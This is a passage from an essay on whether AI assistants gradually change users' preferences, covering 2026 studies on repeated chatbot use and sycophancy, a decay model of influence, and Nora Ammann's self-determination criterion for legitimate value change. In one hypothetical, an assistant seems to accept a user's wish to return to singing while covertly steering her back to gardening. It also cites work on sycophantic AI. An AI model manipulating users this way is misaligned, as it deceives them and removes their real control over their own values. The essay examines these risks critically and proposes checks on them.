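Teng and colleagues say the effect grew over the two weeks, but the later changes weren't statistically significant. Only 47 people returned, and only 26 contributed to the figures on stricter judgements. The chatbot always pushed ratings towards the middle of the scale, where extreme ratings tend to drift anyway when people repeat them. The researchers report that their checks ruled out drift as the explanation, but ratings of the comparison acts averaged close to the middle and would have shown little drift. The researchers also mention that the writing-assistant effect appeared even in people who had been warned about the bias.

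Studies of repeated use mostly measure how people feel about AI and about each other. In *Tailored to you* (2026), participants found a chatbot more competent and useful, and felt closer to it, with each session, whether or not it was personalised. They also told it more about themselves, which would give a predictive adviser more information to use. In *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026), sharing emotions with an AI once made people more likely to choose an AI over a human next time, although the researchers asked them immediately afterwards. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) reports the effect in its title. The research included an experiment with 1,400 Americans, in which those assigned to an AI had 12 conversations with it over three weeks.

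*Long-term Measurements* (2026), a review, says that controlled experiments typically last weeks and that participants tend to drop out of scheduled sessions. *Early Signals of Problematic AI Use* (2026) followed people for a year, but it examined unhealthy use of AI rather than changes in taste. The claim that an assistant could turn a singer into a gardener over ten years is therefore an extrapolation.

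An estimate of the effect of ten years of daily conversations has to account for fading, so it wouldn't be sensible to multiply the effect of one conversation by 3,650. In the 2026 persuasion experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, most of the AI's effect on political attitudes had faded by the follow-up, whereas the reduction in conspiracy beliefs that Costello and colleagues found lasted at least two months. But daily advice can renew an effect before it fades. Suppose each morning's suggestions add 1 point to the gardener's liking and 5% of the accumulated effect wears off each day. The effect levels off at 20 points, where the daily loss equals the daily gain. If she stopped using the assistant, half of it would be gone in two weeks.

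A practical test, then, is to switch the assistant off for a few months. If her enthusiasm faded, the assistant had been sustaining it. If it lasted, that would be some evidence that gardening had become part of her life, but not proof that the preference was authentic, since Beth's devotion to philosophy would also last after the brainwashers left.

### Legitimate value change

Nora Ammann, who writes about AI and changing values, argues in *The Value Change Problem (sequence)* that AI systems should neither cause illegitimate changes in people's values nor prevent legitimate ones. Whether a change is legitimate depends on how it comes about. We can't easily judge a change by its results, because it also alters the values the person would use to judge them.

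Ammann's provisional criterion is self-determination, including whether the person can slow, stop or redirect the change as it happens. She compares people who come to love jazz. One suspects he is missing something and spends weeks listening until he appreciates it. Another joins a cult that uses drugs and coercive persuasion to make its members love jazz. A third becomes obsessed after a recommender system shows them many videos about it. Ammann considers this a mixed case. The gardener is most like the third person. She didn't set out to love gardening, but nobody forced her, and she could ignore any suggestion.

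The criterion applies well to the worry about continuous feedback. Suppose the gardener had told the assistant in the third year that she missed singing. She would have had real control over the change if it had started suggesting choirs, but only the appearance of control if it had agreed and then found a subtler way to bring her back to gardening. A company could check whether users have real control by having test users ask for a change of direction and seeing where the advice led them a year later.

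A change in someone's preferences can be legitimate even if they can't stop it. Parents can't undo having a child, which often changes what they care about, and we don't usually call that change illegitimate. A smoker might also ask a clinic to ignore him if he later begs to leave. Being able to stop a change doesn't guarantee that it's legitimate either, because someone who never notices it has no reason to stop it. The assistant could help by giving users a yearly summary of how their interests had shifted and which of its suggestions had probably contributed, though someone outside the company should write it.

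Ammann's concern about preventing legitimate change counts against the most cautious solutions. An assistant that kept recommending rehearsals because the woman had loved them ten years earlier would also be steering her, since it might hold her to a taste she was outgrowing. Carroll and colleagues found the same fault in the initial-reward objective.

Even if the change was illegitimate, other people can't simply disregard the preference that resulted. Suppose the hospital's staff learn, while the patient is deciding about surgery, that the company's assistant gave her the taste for gardening. If they discounted her garden for that reason, they would be replacing what she wants now with their own choice, since she hasn't wanted to sing for years. They can tell her what they have learned and ask whether it makes any difference to her. If she still wants the operation so that she can get back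 to her garden, they should take that reason seriously, whatever complaint she has against the company.
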